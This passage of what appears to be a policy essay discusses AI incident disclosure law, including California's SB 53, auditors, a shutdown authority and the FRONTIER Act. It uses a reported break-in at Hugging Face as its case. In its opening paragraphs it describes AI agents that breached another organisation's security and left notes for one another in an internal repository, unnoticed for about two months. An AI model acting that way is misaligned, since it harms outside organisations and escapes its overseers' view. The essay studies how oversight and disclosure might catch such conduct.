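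OpenAI revealed the break-in anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that companies will admit serious failures when no law requires it. But Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in itself, so OpenAI may have had little to gain from staying silent.

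OpenAI could also report only what it had noticed. Its researchers later traced the episode to early May, when AI agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, according to Nolan. If nobody at the company had spotted the notes, a reporting duty would have produced no reports for those two months.

In August OpenAI asked California to close this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. The break-in may have changed its mind, but the new duties would also be harder for smaller competitors to afford. OpenAI said its own stronger controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own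 cybersecurity incidents*).

Disclosure did not protect OpenAI from legal action. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena around the start of October and sued in November. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), Bonta's central claim is that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. The state was within its rights, and Hugging Face had done nothing to deserve the attack. Still, another developer's lawyers might conclude that disclosing less is safer.

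By 30 September, with the investigation under way, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations that its models had affected. Some of those organisations might have discovered the activity on their own.

### Does a duty make companies more candid?

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and none has become public, so outsiders don't know whether companies have filed any. California is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. These could show how many incidents companies reported, but not how many they withheld.

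Danish air traffic control provides better evidence. Controllers there used to report about 15 incidents a year. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, banned punishment for most controllers who reported, and made it an offence to break the confidentiality of a report. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, according to the aviation safety website SKYbrary. Because all three changes came at once, we can't tell how much compulsory reporting contributed by itself. The controllers were also individuals worried about their jobs, whereas an AI developer has to think about lawsuits and investors.

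A simple calculation suggests why protection might matter more than the duty to report. Suppose a developer learns that its model behaved dangerously in training. If someone else reveals this, the company loses C, plus a fine, F, for failing to report it. If the company reports it, the company loses R. If p is the chance that someone else reveals it, the company's average loss from staying silent is p(C + F), so it does better to report when p is above R/(C + F).

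| Rule | Cost of reporting (R) | Cost of exposure (C) | Fine (F) | Report if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty and no protection | $50 million | $50 million | 0 | 100%, so never |
| Duty with a small fine | $50 million | $50 million | $1 million | 98% |
| Duty with a very large fine | $50 million | $50 million | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| Protection without a duty | $5 million | $50 million | 0 | 10% |
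| Protection and a small fine | $5 million | $50 million | $1 million | 10% |

The costs are invented, but the fines are realistic. One million dollars is California's maximum, and the European fine of $1.5 billion is 3% of turnover for a company with sales of $50 billion. In this example the European fine has a large effect and the Californian fine has almost none. Limiting what officials can do to a company that reports promptly has a similar effect to the European fine, without requiring such a large penalty.

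If that protection covered lawsuits as well as official penalties, people harmed by a model might lose their compensation. Legislators could avoid this by limiting only what officials may do with the report, but the protection would then be worth less to the company, because victims could still sue.

Under every rule in the table, a developer would keep a fact secret if it had a 2% chance of exposure. Higher fines could change that, and so could giving inspectors the right to look for such facts.

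### Auditors between company and state

An independent auditor could read a company's internal records and tell the government whether the company's reports were complete, without passing on its training methods. The company would have to trust the auditor with its secrets, but fewer of those secrets would reach officials who might use them in a political dispute.

The auditor still needs a legal right to see the evidence. Duball reported that OpenAI fired three safety employees over claims that they had shared confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, during their reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work". The company may have been right about its rules, but an auditor that can see only what the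 company approves can't tell whether something important has been left out.

OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law has a related gap. Its annual audits would test whether a developer followed its safety framework, not whether its public report was complete, and the developer would choose what to redact. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check the omissions. Khan also questions the need for a new auditing industry when there are only about five frontier developers, and thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent. Government assessors wouldn't depend on the developer for their fees, but the company would again worry about what the state does with its information.

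California is building a system of private verification. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the state's experts recommended much stronger powers in November. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training onwards, widen incident reporting and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

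### A duty joined to a use limit

If a government can shut models down, companies have another reason to hide bad news, but a government that learned of an imminent disaster and could do nothing would be failing the public. A law could address both problems by requiring companies to report to an office that cannot punish them, just as NASA cannot punish the American pilots who send it reports. That office could pass a report to the shutdown authority only if it showed an imminent risk of serious harm. Officials could use other reports to get faults fixed and to warn other developers, but not to penalise the company or bargain with it over a contract.

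The legal duty to share should cover facts that outsiders are unlikely to discover, such as strange behaviour in training or a powerful model that the company uses only internally. Testers would then learn that a model exists without depending on the company's goodwill, though they would still need that goodwill for candid remarks, which no statute can require.

The proposed FRONTIER Act has some of these features. Its requirements would increase with a developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the commerce secretary would receive assessors' urgent warnings and also oversees export controls, so the bill would not separate the people who learn about a weakness from those who can punish the company for it.

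Congress is moving slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want uniform national standards in place of differing state rules. Khan warns that under OpenAI's similar proposal, developers would for a time have fewer enforceable duties than they have now if Congress cancelled the state laws before federal officials had working tests and qualified assessors.
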